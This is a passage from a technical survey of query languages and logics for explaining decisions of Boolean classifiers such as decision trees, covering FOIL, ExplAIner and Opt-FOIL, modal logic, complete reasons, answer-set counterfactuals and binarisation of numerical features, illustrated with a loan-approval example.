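The version printed in the ExplAIner paper lacks the ¬ before ∃z, so it is true when some sufficient reason leaves out the feature. The definition in the paper's text is correct. More simply, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone reverses the decision, because if any sufficient reason leaves out a feature, then all the other features together are also a sufficient reason.

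Relevance is harder to write. Its definition asks for a *minimal* reason that contains y, and the usual formula for minimality has an unrestricted "for all". Arenas and colleagues avoid this as follows:

RF(x,y) = Single(y) ∧ Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∃w ∃z (SR(x,w) ∧ Add(z,y,w) ∧ ¬SR(x,z)),

where Add(z,y,w) means that adding the feature y to z gives w. The formula looks for a sufficient reason w, minimal or not, that stops being sufficient without y. Shrinking w to a minimal reason can't remove y, because the result would then be part of z, and z would be sufficient after all. For (0,0,0) and the missing job, one can take w = (0,⊥,0) and z = (⊥,⊥,0), since having both a job and a house would secure the loan.

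### A fixed number of solver calls

Suppose a user wants to know whether (1,1,⊥) is a minimum sufficient reason for the applicant (1,1,0) but not for (1,1,1). The program first checks that it is a sufficient reason for both, which is quick. It then calls the solver to look for a smaller reason for (1,1,0), and the solver proves that there is none. A second call, for (1,1,1), finds (⊥,⊥,1), so the answer is "yes". The same query would take at most two calls on a tree with a thousand features.

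This works for every ExplAIner query, because each query combines a fixed number of formulas from the quantified layer, and evaluating each formula is a problem in NP. Such combinations of NP problems form the *Boolean hierarchy*. Its first level is NP. The second contains problems of the form "A has the answer yes and B has the answer no", where A and B are in NP. The query about the two applicants has this form. The third level adds "or C has the answer yes", and the levels continue to alternate in this way. Every fixed query belongs to some level, which is the same for every model.

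ExplAIner thus does better than its designers required, since they would have allowed the number of solver calls to grow polynomially with the size of the model. They also proved that, for each level of the Boolean hierarchy, the language has a query that is hard for that level, even on decision trees. For level k, the proof attaches k trees to a chain of selector features. Each tree encodes a different satisfiability problem, and the query combines the k answers. Q-DT-FOIL has the same upper and lower bounds on decision trees.

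The theorem limits the number of solver calls but not the time each one takes. A call can still take exponential time in the worst case, and the formula given to the solver grows with the size of the tree.

In the 2023 prototype's formula for finding a smaller reason z, each feature of z has three Boolean variables, one each for 0, 1 and ⊥, and exactly one of them must be true. To express AllPos(z), Arenas and colleagues give each tree node a variable meaning "some completion of z reaches this node". The clauses make the root reachable. If a node is reachable, they make its 0-branch reachable unless z sets the tested feature to 1, and its 1-branch reachable unless z sets it to 0. They also forbid reaching any rejecting leaf. This is the procedure in the table, except that the solver finds z while the clauses encode its paths. For ≼, the prototype counts defined features with sequential counters,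 which Narodytska and colleagues also used for binarised neurons. The counters need on the order of n² extra variables and clauses.

### Models other than trees

Q-DT-FOIL applies only to decision trees because its formulas refer to nodes. ExplAIner's guarantee holds for any type of model that has fast algorithms for AllPos and AllNeg. OBDDs, FBDDs and the more general d-DNNF circuits qualify, because one can fix the defined features and count the accepted completions.

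Arenas and colleagues also include two restricted kinds of formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). In a *2-CNF* formula, each clause has at most two literals. The loan rule can be written this way, as (J ∨ G) ∧ (H ∨ G). In a *Horn* formula, each clause has at most one unnegated feature. To check AllPos(x) on any CNF formula, one fills in the values from x and tests whether every clause is certain to be true. With x = (1,1,⊥), J makes the first clause true and H the second, so the bank accepts every completion. AllNeg(x) means that the formula left after filling in x has no satisfying assignment. Fast algorithms can check this for 2-CNF and Horn formulas, but the problem is coNP-complete for CNF in general.

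For general CNF formulas, every ExplAIner query that doesn't mention AllNeg is still guaranteed to be in the Boolean hierarchy. This includes queries for nearest counterfactuals, since the formula above uses only AllPos, and queries for sufficient reasons for accepted applicants. A sufficient reason for a rejection needs AllNeg, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. For formulas in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and" terms, the guarantee instead covers queries that don't mention AllPos.

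The guarantee does not cover neural networks with yes/no inputs. Barceló and colleagues showed that checking whether one candidate is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, so a search for a smaller reason would need another search to test each candidate. Shi and colleagues compiled small digit classifiers into sentential decision diagrams, and the guarantee does cover those compiled versions.

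## How is an explanation computed once it has been specified?

An applicant who asks why the bank approved a loan usually can't propose a reason. ExplAIner guarantees only that a program can check a proposed reason with a fixed number of solver calls. Finding a reason by checking every candidate is impractical, because an application's 30 features, for example, have about a billion subsets.

For some queries, finding an answer is much harder than checking one. Take

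Q(x,y,z) = SUF(x,y) ∧ ¬∃w (SUF(w,z) ∧ x ⊆ w ∧ AllNeg(w)).

The parameters y and z only mark which features x and w, respectively, must define. With y = (⊥,0,⊥) and z = (⊥,0,0), the query searches for a value of H such that, whatever the value of G, some value of J gets the loan. The answer is x = (⊥,1,⊥). A homeowner with a guarantor gets the loan with or without a stable job, and one without a guarantor gets it with a stable job. The condition fails for x = (⊥,0,⊥) because the bank rejects everyone who has neither a house nor a guarantor.

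One solver call can check a given x by looking for a w that breaks the condition. Finding an x requires putting "there is an x" in front of "for all w", the nesting that ExplAIner's syntax forbids within a query. In the ExplAIner paper, Arenas and colleagues proved that if a program could always find an answer to this query on decision trees with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Pᴺᴾ. Their proof encodes statements of the form "there is a choice of p such that for every q, at least one of these terms is true". The tree has a selector feature for each term, which works like J in the example.

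### Asking for the best answer

The remedy is a smaller language whose queries all ask for a best solution. Arenas and colleagues first did this for decision trees with OPT-DT-FOIL, in the paper whose conference version appeared in November 2024. Opt-FOIL, from the 2026 paper, is the counterpart for Boolean models in general. In both, a query has the form

min[φ(x), ρ(y,z)].

The condition φ defines what counts as an explanation, and the order ρ(y,z) means that y is better than z. An answer is any explanation x for which no better explanation exists. In Opt-FOIL, φ comes from ExplAIner's quantified layer and ρ from its atomic layer, so the order can't depend on the model's decisions.

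| Explanation for applicant u | Condition on x | y is better than z if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal sufficient reason | SR(u,x) | y ⊂ z |
| Minimum sufficient reason | SR(u,x) | y ≺ z |
| Nearest counterfactual | x is full and gets the opposite decision | y is closer to u than z is |
| Most distant input with the same decision | x is full and gets the same decision | y is farther from u than z is |

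The earlier formula LEH(u,y,z) means that y is at least as close to u as z is, so "closer" is LEH(u,y,z) ∧ ¬LEH(u,z,y).

### Which orders are allowed

The order must be a *strict partial order*, meaning that nothing is better than itself, and that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c. These rules exclude cycles. Suppose a user defined "better" as y ≠ z. Then (⊥,⊥,1) would be better than (1,1,⊥) and vice versa, so neither could be a best answer, and a search for improvements could go back and forth between them. Without cycles, any query that has a solution has a best one, because there are only finitely many partial instances.

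Software that accepts user-defined orders has to verify this property for every possible number of features. Since the order uses only ⊆ and ≼, the two rules can be written as a single formula in the atomic layer, and the translation into Presburger arithmetic makes it possible to decide whether that formula always holds. The general upper bound on the memory required is triple exponential in the length of the order's definition. Arenas and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, because useful orders should be short and simple. The check also doesn't involve the model, so it only has to run once for each order.

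The earlier paper gives a better bound of double exponential time, but its algorithm only tries numbers of features up to a fixed limit. This limit is valid only if a formula of given depth can't distinguish between larger numbers, and the formula for an even number of features is a counterexample. The slower check is therefore more reliable.

### An order that ignores gender

Arenas and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want gender to count when comparing explanations. In the loan model, let the house play this role. The user supplies v₁ = (⊥,0,⊥) and v₂ = (⊥,1,⊥), which identify the feature. Let Strip(y,y′) mean that y′ is y with this feature left undefined. The order is then

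∃y′ ∃z′ (Strip(y,y′) ∧ Strip(z,z′) ∧ y′ ⊂ z′).

An explanation may still mention a feature that the comparison ignores. For the applicant (1,1,1), the reasons (⊥,⊥,1) and (⊥,1,1) differ only in the house, which the comparison ignores, so neither is better. Both are best answers, and the program may return the second, which mentions the house unnecessarily.

To keep the house out of the answer, one has to change the condition instead, by adding ¬(v₁ ⊆ x) ∧ ¬(v₂ ⊆ x) to SR(u,x). The only best answer for (1,1,1) is then (⊥,⊥,1). There is no answer for (1,1,0) because the house was decisive, which is also why the bias query classified that decision as biased. A compromise is an order that puts every reason without the house ahead of every reason with it and otherwise compares them by ⊂. This is also a strict partial order, and it still gives (1,1,⊥) for (1,1,0).

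### Improving a solution until nothing is better

The algorithm for both languages is a simple descent:

1. Ask the solver for any x that satisfies φ. If there is none, answer "no".
2. Ask for another solution that is strictly better than the current one.
3. If the solver finds one, make it the current solution and repeat step 2. Otherwise, return the current solution.

An NP oracle only answers yes or no, so in theory the program has to construct each solution one feature at a time. It checks whether some solution has a 0 on the first feature, then whether some solution has a 1, and leaves the feature undefined if both answers are "no". It then fixes this value and moves on to the next feature, which takes at most 2n calls for n features. In practice, a SAT solver returns the values along with its "yes", so one call is enough.

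Suppose we want a minimal sufficient reason for (1,1,1), and the solver starts with the whole application. The run could go as follows:

| Call | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | any sufficient reason | (1,1,1) |
| 2 | one strictly inside (1,1,1) | (1,⊥,1) |
| 3 | one strictly inside (1,⊥,1) | (⊥,⊥,1) |
| 4 | one strictly inside (⊥,⊥,1) | none |

The answer is (⊥,⊥,1), the guarantor alone. If the second call had returned (1,1,⊥), the third would have found no smaller sufficient reason within it, and the answer would have been the job and the house, which is also minimal. With ≺ as the order, the third call would instead search for any sufficient reason with fewer than two features and find (⊥,⊥,1), even though it shares no features with (1,1,⊥). The descent to a minimum reason therefore always ends at the guarantor.

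Computing minimal reasons on a decision tree doesn't require the solver, since dropping features one at a time, as described earlier, is enough. The descent is useful because the same program also handles the harder queries.

### Why the descent is short

With ⊂ or ≺, every improvement removes at least one feature, so there are at most n improvements. For nearest counterfactuals, every improvement reduces the distance by at least one, so the limit is the same. A user-defined order might seem to allow many more improvements. For example, if the order could treat full instances as binary numbers and prefer smaller ones, the search might take 2ⁿ − 1 improvements.

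Arenas and colleagues proved that no allowed order permits this, because ⊆ and ≼ treat all features alike. Suppose an order without parameters made (1,⊥,⊥) better than (⊥,⊥,1). Swapping the job and guarantor features everywhere leaves ⊆ and ≼ unchanged, so (⊥,⊥,1) would also be better than (1,⊥,⊥). By the second rule for strict partial orders, (1,⊥,⊥) would then be better than itself, which the first rule forbids.

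The argument works for any two partial instances with the same number of 0s, 1s and ⊥s. Some rearrangement of the features turns one into the other, and repeating it often enough returns every feature to its original place. If one instance were better than the other, it would therefore be better than itself, which is impossible. Each solution in a descent must therefore have a different combination of counts, and with n features there are only (n+1)(n+2)/2 combinations. The loan model has 10 combinations, and a 784-pixel image has 308,505, compared with 3⁷⁸⁴ partial instances.

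Parameters distinguish some features from others, so only rearrangements that leave the parameters unchanged can be used. The number of combinations is still polynomial, but the published general bound for an order with two parameters has degree 26. That bound is far too loose for the order that ignores the house, because its two parameters single out just one feature and each improvement removes at least one of the others.

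Every Opt-FOIL query can therefore be computed with polynomially many oracle calls, on the same types of model for which ExplAIner's guarantee holds. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some ExplAIner queries, including Q, cannot be expressed in Opt-FOIL.

### A second reason, or a shared one

Suppose the applicant (1,1,1) has received the explanation r = (⊥,⊥,1) and wants another. The user keeps the order ⊂ and changes the condition to

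SR(u,x) ∧ ¬(r ⊆ x).

This excludes r and everything that contains it, and the descent returns (1,1,⊥). The result is always a minimal reason in the ordinary sense, because any smaller reason would also avoid r, so the descent would not have stopped. Excluding (1,1,⊥) as well leaves no solutions, which proves that the applicant has only two minimal reasons. However, each further reason requires a longer formula, and there can be many reasons. Arenas and colleagues list enumerating and ranking explanations as future work.

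A reason x that covers two applicants, u and v, must satisfy SR(u,x) ∧ SR(v,x). With u = (1,1,1) and v = (1,1,0), the answer is x = (1,1,⊥). If the bank had rejected one of them, the first call would have shown that no shared reason exists.

The ExplAIner paper warns that a minimal shared reason may not be minimal for either applicant. This is correct under the order ≺. In this example, (1,1,⊥) is the smallest shared reason, but the applicant (1,1,1) has a smaller reason of its own. Under ⊂, a minimal shared reason is always minimal for both applicants, because any smaller reason for one would be part of the shared reason and so fit the other too, and the descent would have continued.

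This also makes it possible to check whether two applicants share a *minimum* reason, a question that ExplAIner's syntax excluded. One computes a minimum reason for each applicant and a smallest reason that they share. The applicants share a minimum reason exactly when all three reasons are the same size. In the example, the sizes are 1, 2 and 2, so they don't share one.

### The prototype

Arenas and colleagues implemented OPT-DT-FOIL and Q-DT-FOIL in Go. The program first simplifies the query, for instance by removing double negations and evaluating parts that contain only constants. It then translates the query into clauses and passes them to a SAT solver of the user's choice.

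The loan tree that tests G first shows how the earlier encoding of AllPos(z) works. Let g₁ mean that z has a 1 on G, with j₀, j₁ and h₁ defined in the same way, and let r_J and r_H mean that some completion reaches the test of J or H. The clauses then simplify to

(g₁ ∨ r_J) ∧ (¬r_J ∨ j₁) ∧ (¬r_J ∨ j₀ ∨ r_H) ∧ (¬r_H ∨ h₁).

If z doesn't set G to 1, some completion reaches the test of J. Then z must set J to 1, or a completion would reach the rejecting leaf below that test. With J set to 1, a completion reaches the test of H, so z must also set H to 1. The clauses therefore allow exactly the partial instances that guarantee the loan.

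When the program negates a formula, it negates only the clauses that express the predicate itself. It does not negate the separate clauses that ensure every feature has exactly one of the values 0, 1 and ⊥. If it did, the solver could make "not AllPos(z)" true by giving some feature no value.

### Tests on random data and digits

For the timing tests, Arenas and colleagues trained decision trees on random yes/no data with random labels, which let them vary the number of features and nodes. Each time is an average over 24 datasets and eight instances. Queries took on the order of seconds on trees with up to thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The time to find a minimal sufficient reason depended strongly on the size of the tree, while the time to find the most distant input with the same decision seemed to depend only on the number of features. As in the tests of the FOIL prototype,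 trees trained on random labels may differ from those trained on real data.

They also used the MNIST digits, making each pixel black or white by applying a threshold of 70 to its grey value (from 0 to 255). Each tree's task was to distinguish one digit from all the others. They concede that decision trees are an unnatural choice for images, but the 784 pixels make the test demanding and the explanations are easy to display.

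For trees with 500 leaves, the smallest sufficient reason for recognising a 1 was a slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it. Adding one white pixel to a picture of a 3 changed its classification. An 8 kept its classification when every pixel was inverted. The paper interprets this as some indifference to the roles of black and white, but it could also mean that the tree gives most images the same decision.

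For a tree that detects 1s, the smallest determinant feature set lay around the centre of the image. One suggested use of this result is to crop the borders. A tree with 500 leaves has 499 tests, so it must ignore at least 285 of the 784 pixels. The result shows which pixels this tree uses, but a different model might make good use of others.

### What the software still lacks

The prototype handles all the queries in the paper, but not every query in the two languages. Arenas and colleagues know of no efficient way to translate arbitrary atomic formulas into clauses, so they wrote encodings by hand for the common ones. A user who defines a new order may have to write an encoding for it. Queries are fixed when the program is compiled, so it is awkward to refine one after seeing an answer. To speed up the descent, they suggest incremental solving, in which the solver reuses work from earlier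 calls.

The ExplAIner paper reports no implementation of Opt-FOIL, and none seems to have appeared since. Available software still tends to offer a fixed set of explanation types. For example, PyXAI's *Class ExplainerDT (extends Explainer)* documents a Python tool for decision trees that has separate methods for computing sufficient, contrastive and preferred explanations and for identifying necessary and relevant features.

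## What other logics were proposed for Boolean classifiers?

While Arenas and colleagues were developing FOIL and its successors, other researchers built logics for the same yes/no models, starting from modal logic, quantified Boolean formulas, logic programming or user preferences. The loan model is large enough to show how they differ.

### A modality for "whatever the other features are"

An explanation of a decision usually concerns what would stay the same if some features changed. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, argued that modal logic, the logic of what must or could be the case, is the natural language for this. Their formulas are true or false of one full instance at a time. The atom J is true if the applicant has a job, and t(1) is true if the model accepts the applicant. For any set X of features,

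- [X]φ means that φ is true of every input that agrees with the applicant on the features in X;
- ⟨X⟩φ means that φ is true of at least one such input.

For the applicant (1,1,1), [{G}]t(1) is true, because the model accepts all four inputs with a guarantor. [{J}]t(1) is false because of (1,0,0). So [X]t(1) means that the applicant's values on X are a sufficient reason for acceptance. The job and the house together are a *minimal* one if

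[{J,H}]t(1) ∧ ⟨{J}⟩t(0) ∧ ⟨{H}⟩t(0),

which is true of (1,1,1), with (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) as the witnesses.

The formula for bias is much shorter in this logic than in FOIL, because features have names. An acceptance is biased if t(1) ∧ ⟨N⟩t(0) holds, where N is the set of unprotected features. If the house is protected, N is {J,G}, and the formula is true of (1,1,0) but not of (1,1,1).

Liu and Lorini also define a conditional, φ ⇒ ψ, which means that ψ is true of all the closest inputs that satisfy φ. For (1,1,1), the closest rejected inputs are (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). The formula t(0) ⇒ ¬G is therefore true (every nearest counterfactual lacks the guarantor), while t(0) ⇒ ¬J is false. The conditional abbreviates a formula that goes through the subsets of the features by size, so the full formula's length grows exponentially with the number of features.

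Their models can leave out impossible inputs, which an earlier conference version did not allow. Suppose nobody without a job owns a house. Leaving out the impossible inputs (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) makes [{H}]t(1) true of (1,1,1), so owning a house is a sufficient reason by itself. A FOIL user could get the same effect with a parameter, but would have to write the restriction into every query.

Two extensions are useful to a bank. The first adds the formula [0 := φ]ψ, which means that ψ would be true if the model rejected everyone who satisfies φ. For example, [0 := ¬J][{G}]t(1) means that a guarantor would still be enough if the bank turned away everyone without a job. Rewriting rules remove the new operator and leave [{G}](J ∧ t(1)), which is false. The other adds Kφ, which means that φ is true of every input that matches the entries available to the system. If the form shows a house and no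 guarantor but the job entry is missing, neither K t(1) nor K t(0) is true, but K(J → t(1)) is.

Liu and Lorini's complexity results concern whether *any* classifier makes a formula true, whereas the results for FOIL concern whether a given classifier does. For a fixed, finite set of features, Liu and Lorini's problem takes polynomial time, but this bound treats the number of features as a constant, and five features already allow 2³² classifiers, more than four billion. With an unlimited supply of features, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and so provably outside NP. It becomes NP-complete if the only modality is [∅], which means "for all inputs". These results don't show how long a query on a large decision tree would take, and Liu and Lorini left the use of SAT solvers to future work.

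Later papers applied the same logic to other settings. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) covers an observer who doesn't know which of many possible classifiers is in use. A minimal sufficient reason may then not exist. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) applies the logic to legal precedents and adds a third output, "?", for undecided cases.

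### All the reasons in one formula

The decision on applicant (1,1,1) has two minimal sufficient reasons, and other decisions can have exponentially many. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proposed joining all of a decision's minimal sufficient reasons with "or" and called the result the *complete reason* for the decision.

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, showed how to obtain this formula without listing the reasons first. A *literal* is a feature or its negation, and φ|ℓ is the formula φ with the literal ℓ set to true. Their operator is

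∀ℓ·φ = (φ|ℓ) ∧ (ℓ ∨ φ|¬ℓ).

It keeps the accepted inputs whose acceptance doesn't depend on the opposite value, ¬ℓ. Applying it once for each of the applicant's values, in any order, gives the complete reason.

For (1,1,1), the literals are J, H and G, and φ is G ∨ (J ∧ H).

1. For G, φ|G is true and φ|¬G is J ∧ H, so the result is G ∨ (J ∧ H), the same formula as before.
2. For J, φ|J is G ∨ H and φ|¬J is G, so the result is (G ∨ H) ∧ (J ∨ G), which is again equivalent to G ∨ (J ∧ H).
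3. H works in the same way as J.

The complete reason for this decision is therefore the loan rule itself. The rule's *prime implicants*, G and J ∧ H, are the decision's two minimal sufficient reasons. A prime implicant is an "and" term that guarantees the formula is true, but would not if any literal were removed.

The operator has a larger effect for (1,1,0), whose third literal is ¬G. Here φ|¬G is J ∧ H and φ|G is true, so ∀¬G·φ is J ∧ H, and the other two literals change nothing. For a formula in conjunctive normal form, a shortcut is to delete the opposite of each of the applicant's literals from every clause. Deleting G from (J ∨ G) ∧ (H ∨ G) gives J ∧ H.

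The clauses of the complete reason are informative too. To lose the loan, (1,1,1) has to make one of the clauses J ∨ G and H ∨ G false, which means giving up the guarantor and either the job or the house. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls such clauses *necessary reasons* if no literal can go, and each one describes a smallest set of changes in the sense that no part of it would reverse the decision. (Another set may still contain fewer changes.)

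The complete reason also answers the earlier question about two applicants. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) proves that an applicant's complete reason is true of exactly those inputs whose decisions share a justification with the applicant's. The input (1,1,1) satisfies J ∧ H, so it shares a justification with (1,1,0), while (0,0,1) doesn't satisfy it and gets the loan for a different reason. Once the formula is available, testing another applicant only requires evaluating it.

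Darwiche and Hirth also used minimal sufficient reasons to detect bias. A classifier is biased exactly when some decision has such a reason containing a protected feature, even if that decision is itself unbiased. If the house feature H is protected, the decision on (1,1,1) is unbiased, but J ∧ H is one of its reasons, so the model must make a biased decision on someone else.

They compute complete reasons on circuits in which every "or" gate branches on a feature, a class that includes decision trees and OBDDs. The loan tree that tests G first corresponds to G ∨ (¬G ∧ J ∧ H). Setting the literals that (1,1,1) doesn't satisfy to false would leave only G and lose the other reason. The algorithm therefore first adds to each "or" gate the case in which both branches would accept, here J ∧ H, and then sets ¬G to false. The result is G ∨ (J ∧ H). Both steps take time linear in the circuit's size,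 and existing compilers such as C2D and D4 produce suitable circuits.

Despite this speed, finding a small sufficient reason on a decision tree is NP-complete. The circuit for the complete reason is small, but its shortest prime implicant can be hard to find.

A FOIL variable stands for a partial instance, which is an "and" of feature values, so it can't stand for a complete reason, which generally needs "or". FOIL can still define the inputs that satisfy a complete reason, with the formula ∃y (MSR(x,y) ∧ y ⊆ z). Darwiche's operators transform the model's formula, but they don't form a language in which a user can freely combine questions about reasons.

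### Counterfactuals from rules

Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, expresses the search for a counterfactual as a set of rules, called an *answer-set program*, and uses a general-purpose solver to carry it out. A rule "head ← body" means that if the body holds, so must the head. A head may contain alternatives, and each consistent way of choosing among them gives a separate solution, called an answer set or stable model.

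Leaving out some bookkeeping, the main rule for the loan model is

E(j′,h,g,do) ∨ E(j,h′,g,do) ∨ E(j,h,g′,do) ← E(j,h,g,⋆), C(j,h,g,1),

where j′ is the opposite value of j, C gives the classifier's decision, ⋆ marks any input the program has reached, and "do" marks one that it has just changed. If the classifier still accepts the current input, the rule changes one more feature. Other rules forbid a return to the original input, mark an input with "s" for "stop" once the classifier rejects it, and discard solutions in which the decision never changes.

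From (1,1,1), the program may remove the job, which leaves the decision as it is, and then the guarantor, which leads to (0,1,0). Other choices end at (1,0,0) or (0,0,0). To keep only the nearest counterfactuals, Bertossi adds *weak constraints*, which a solution may violate at a cost:

:~ E(j,h,g,o), E(j′,h′,g′,s), j ≠ j′

Here "o" marks the original input, and j and j′ may now be any two values. Each feature has one such constraint, so every changed feature adds one point. The solver keeps the solutions with the lowest total, which are (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) with two points each. FOIL can't define nearest counterfactuals, but this programming language can because it has minimisation built in.

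The solutions also yield a *responsibility score* for each of the applicant's values. The score is 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest counterfactual that changes that value and makes no unnecessary changes. For (1,1,0), the job and the house score 1 and the missing guarantor scores 0. For (1,1,1), all three values score ½, so the scores don't show that every nearest counterfactual removes the guarantor. A user can find this out by asking what holds in all the solutions (the *skeptical* semantics) instead of in at least one (the *brave* semantics).

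Adding domain knowledge takes one more line. If nobody without a job owns a house, the hard constraint

← E(0,1,g,⋆)

throws out every solution that passes through such an input, and (1,0,0) is the only nearest counterfactual left. Bertossi uses similar constraints to keep advice practical, for instance by forbidding any change that makes an applicant younger.

Such a constraint can discard correct answers if it applies to every input the program reaches, as it does in Bertossi's examples. Suppose applicants always have both a job and a house or neither. The only possible rejected input is then (0,0,0). But the program changes one feature at a time, so every route from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0) passes through an input with a job or a house but not both. The constraint would rule out these routes and discard the only correct answer. Applying it to the inputs marked "s" instead avoids this.

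Bertossi proves that, for some polynomial-time classifiers, deciding whether a responsibility score exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete. The theorem defines size as the length of the record plus the number of all possible inputs. Trying every input would take polynomial time in that size, so the result only makes sense as hardness in the number of features. The programs have matching complexity. Answer-set programs with disjunctions in their rule heads can reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but the structure of these programs keeps them at the first, apart from a small increase in complexity from the weak constraints.

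The programs run on the DLV family of solvers, and Bertossi prints working code. The classifier can be a table, a set of rules or an external Python function, so the method doesn't need access to the model's internals. This generality takes a lot of computation. In the printed example, the rule that calls the Python function covers every combination of feature values, which means about a billion calls for 30 yes/no features.

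### The largest change that makes no difference

The statement "you would still get the loan even without a guarantor, because you have a job and a house" is true of (1,1,1). Darwiche and Hirth define such a statement as true when, after the change, the decision stays the same and the stated reason is its only minimal sufficient reason.

In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano and colleagues look instead for the input that differs from the original in the most features but gets the same decision, because they think a larger difference makes a more convincing explanation. ExplAIner can also define this input, but they add algorithms that find it directly and a way for users to choose among equally distant inputs.

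The applicant (1,0,1) has a job and a guarantor but no house. On a decision tree, the algorithm counts, for each path to a leaf with the same decision, the tests on which the path matches the applicant. It picks a path with the fewest matches, keeps the applicant's values on those tests and changes all the others. In the loan tree that tests G first, the path "G is 1" matches once and gives (0,1,1). The path "G is 0, J is 1, H is 1" also matches once, on J, and gives (1,1,0). Both inputs are two changes away from the applicant, which is the farthest possible because the model rejects the only input three changes away.

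A preference rule breaks the tie. The rule

¬G ≻ ¬J

means that the user would rather hear about doing without the guarantor than about doing without the job. An explanation's rank is the position of the first item on the list that it satisfies, so (1,1,0) ranks first and (0,1,1) second. A rule can also have a condition. With "← ¬H" at the end, it would apply only to explanations in which the applicant has no house, and both answers would count as equally good.

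Preferences never outweigh distance, so an explanation with fewer changes is never chosen over one with more, even if the user prefers it. This matters because some changes are more informative than others. Both answers for (1,0,1) give the applicant a house, which counts as one of the two changes even though it could only have helped.

Finding a largest change, or a best one under a single unconditional ranking, takes polynomial time on perceptrons and FBDDs, the class of diagrams that includes decision trees. For arbitrary sets of rules, Alfano and colleagues show only that checking whether an explanation is best is in coNP. For multilayer perceptrons, this check is coNP-complete even with a single ranking.

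Later research on these explanations includes *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). *ReasonX* (2026), a declarative approach for decision trees, returns conditions on the features and simplifies them, though not necessarily to a minimal set. It argues that sufficient reasons make no sense for an applicant with missing details, because the decision may depend on how those details are filled in. This objection applies to the usual definition of sufficient reasons, but hardly to FOIL, in which one can ask whether an incomplete application can be filled in so that it is accepted.

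### Quantifying over feature sets, and optimising

In Liu and Lorini's logic, one can write that a *given* set X is a determinant feature set, one that settles every decision:

[∅]((t(1) → [X]t(1)) ∧ (t(0) → [X]t(0))).

But X is written into the formula itself, so a variable can't stand for it. To ask whether *some* set of at most ten features determines every decision, a user would have to write one such formula for each candidate set and join them all with "or". With 30 features, there are about 53 million such sets. In FOIL, a single formula can express this question for models of any size by quantifying over partial instances.

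| Approach | How feature sets enter | What it optimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FOIL | as values of variables | only what inclusion can express, such as minimal reasons |
| Modal logic | spelled out in the formula | distance, by listing subsets |
| Complete reasons | through the literals of one formula | nothing beyond minimality |
| Answer-set counterfactuals | as the solver's choice of changes to one input | the number of changes |
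| Even-if explanations | as changes to one input | the number of changes, then preferences |
| Opt-FOIL | as values of variables | any allowed order the user defines |

Opt-FOIL is the only one of the six that offers both user-defined optimisation and variables for feature sets. It can also express the even-if preferences, because an order can compare distances first and then test for feature values that the user supplies as parameters. But Bertossi's programs have a practical advantage for finding nearest counterfactuals today, because they run on existing solvers and users can add constraints without writing new code to translate them into clauses.

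## What happens to numerical features when a model is made Boolean?

FOIL, ExplAIner and the other logics for Boolean classifiers need yes/no features, but most real data contain numbers such as age and income. *Binarisation* replaces each number with one or more yes/no features. Binarising the data before training, as in the MNIST experiment with black-and-white pixels, produces a model trained only on the yes/no features, and queries can only be about that model. To query an existing model that uses numbers, one has to convert it without changing its decisions, which is possible for decision trees.

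### Intervals are enough for a tree

Each node of a numerical decision tree compares one feature with one constant. If a tree's only tests of age are "age ≤ 16" and "age ≤ 24", it can distinguish only three age groups: up to 16, over 16 and up to 24, and over 24. Ages 17 and 19 are in the same group, so they always lead to the same decision if the other features are equal. The same reasoning applies to random forests, whose trees also compare single features with constants. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tree with two thresholds for one number and one for another, which sorts infinitely many inputs into 3 × 2 = 6 cases.

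A query may need a numerical feature split into finer intervals than the tree does. In the FOIL paper, Arenas and colleagues start with age thresholds of 16 and 24, then add a query about students aged 18 or under. Some people between 16 and 24 meet that condition and others don't, so 18 must become a threshold too. This gives four intervals: up to 16, over 16 to 18, over 18 to 24, and over 24. The conversion therefore depends on the query as well as the tree, and must be redone when a query introduces a new constant.

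The prototype's readable syntax hides this step. A user can ask whether the model predicts good grades for any student aged 18 or under who is male or has internet at home, and the software works out the intervals. However, the syntax only compares features with constants, so a user can't require one student to be older than another. No fixed set of thresholds could express this, because two students in the same interval can still differ in age.

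### Three codes for an interval

Several codes can represent an interval as yes/no features, or bits. The table shows three of them for the thresholds 16, 18 and 24.

| Age | Interval code: one bit per interval | Threshold code: ≤ 16? ≤ 18? ≤ 24? | First-1 code: the first 1 marks the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1000 | 111 | 100, 101, 110 or 111 |
| 17 | 0100 | 011 | 010 or 011 |
| 20 | 0010 | 001 | 001 |
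| 30 | 0001 | 000 | 000 |

The threshold code is the simplest for a tree, because each numerical test becomes a test of one bit and the tree keeps its shape. But only four of its eight combinations are possible. The combination 100, for example, describes someone who is both at most 16 and over 18. If FOIL's variables range over such combinations, even simple queries can get wrong answers. Suppose a tree accepts exactly the people aged 16 or under, and a user asks whether it accepts anyone over 18. The tree tests only the first bit and the query restricts only the second, so 100 satisfies both and the answer is wrongly "yes". The user could exclude the impossible combinations in the query, but this takes one condition for each pair of neighbouring thresholds, so the query would grow with the model.

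The FOIL prototype uses the first-1 code, in which every combination of bits stands for a real interval. "Over 18" means that the first two bits are 0, which rules out "16 or under", so the answer is correctly "no". But "age ≤ 24" is now true if any of the three bits is 1, so a tree needs up to three nodes to test it, and the test can succeed at each one. Each success needs its own copy of everything that follows. Ten such tests in a row, on ten different features, would lead to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of the part after the last test.

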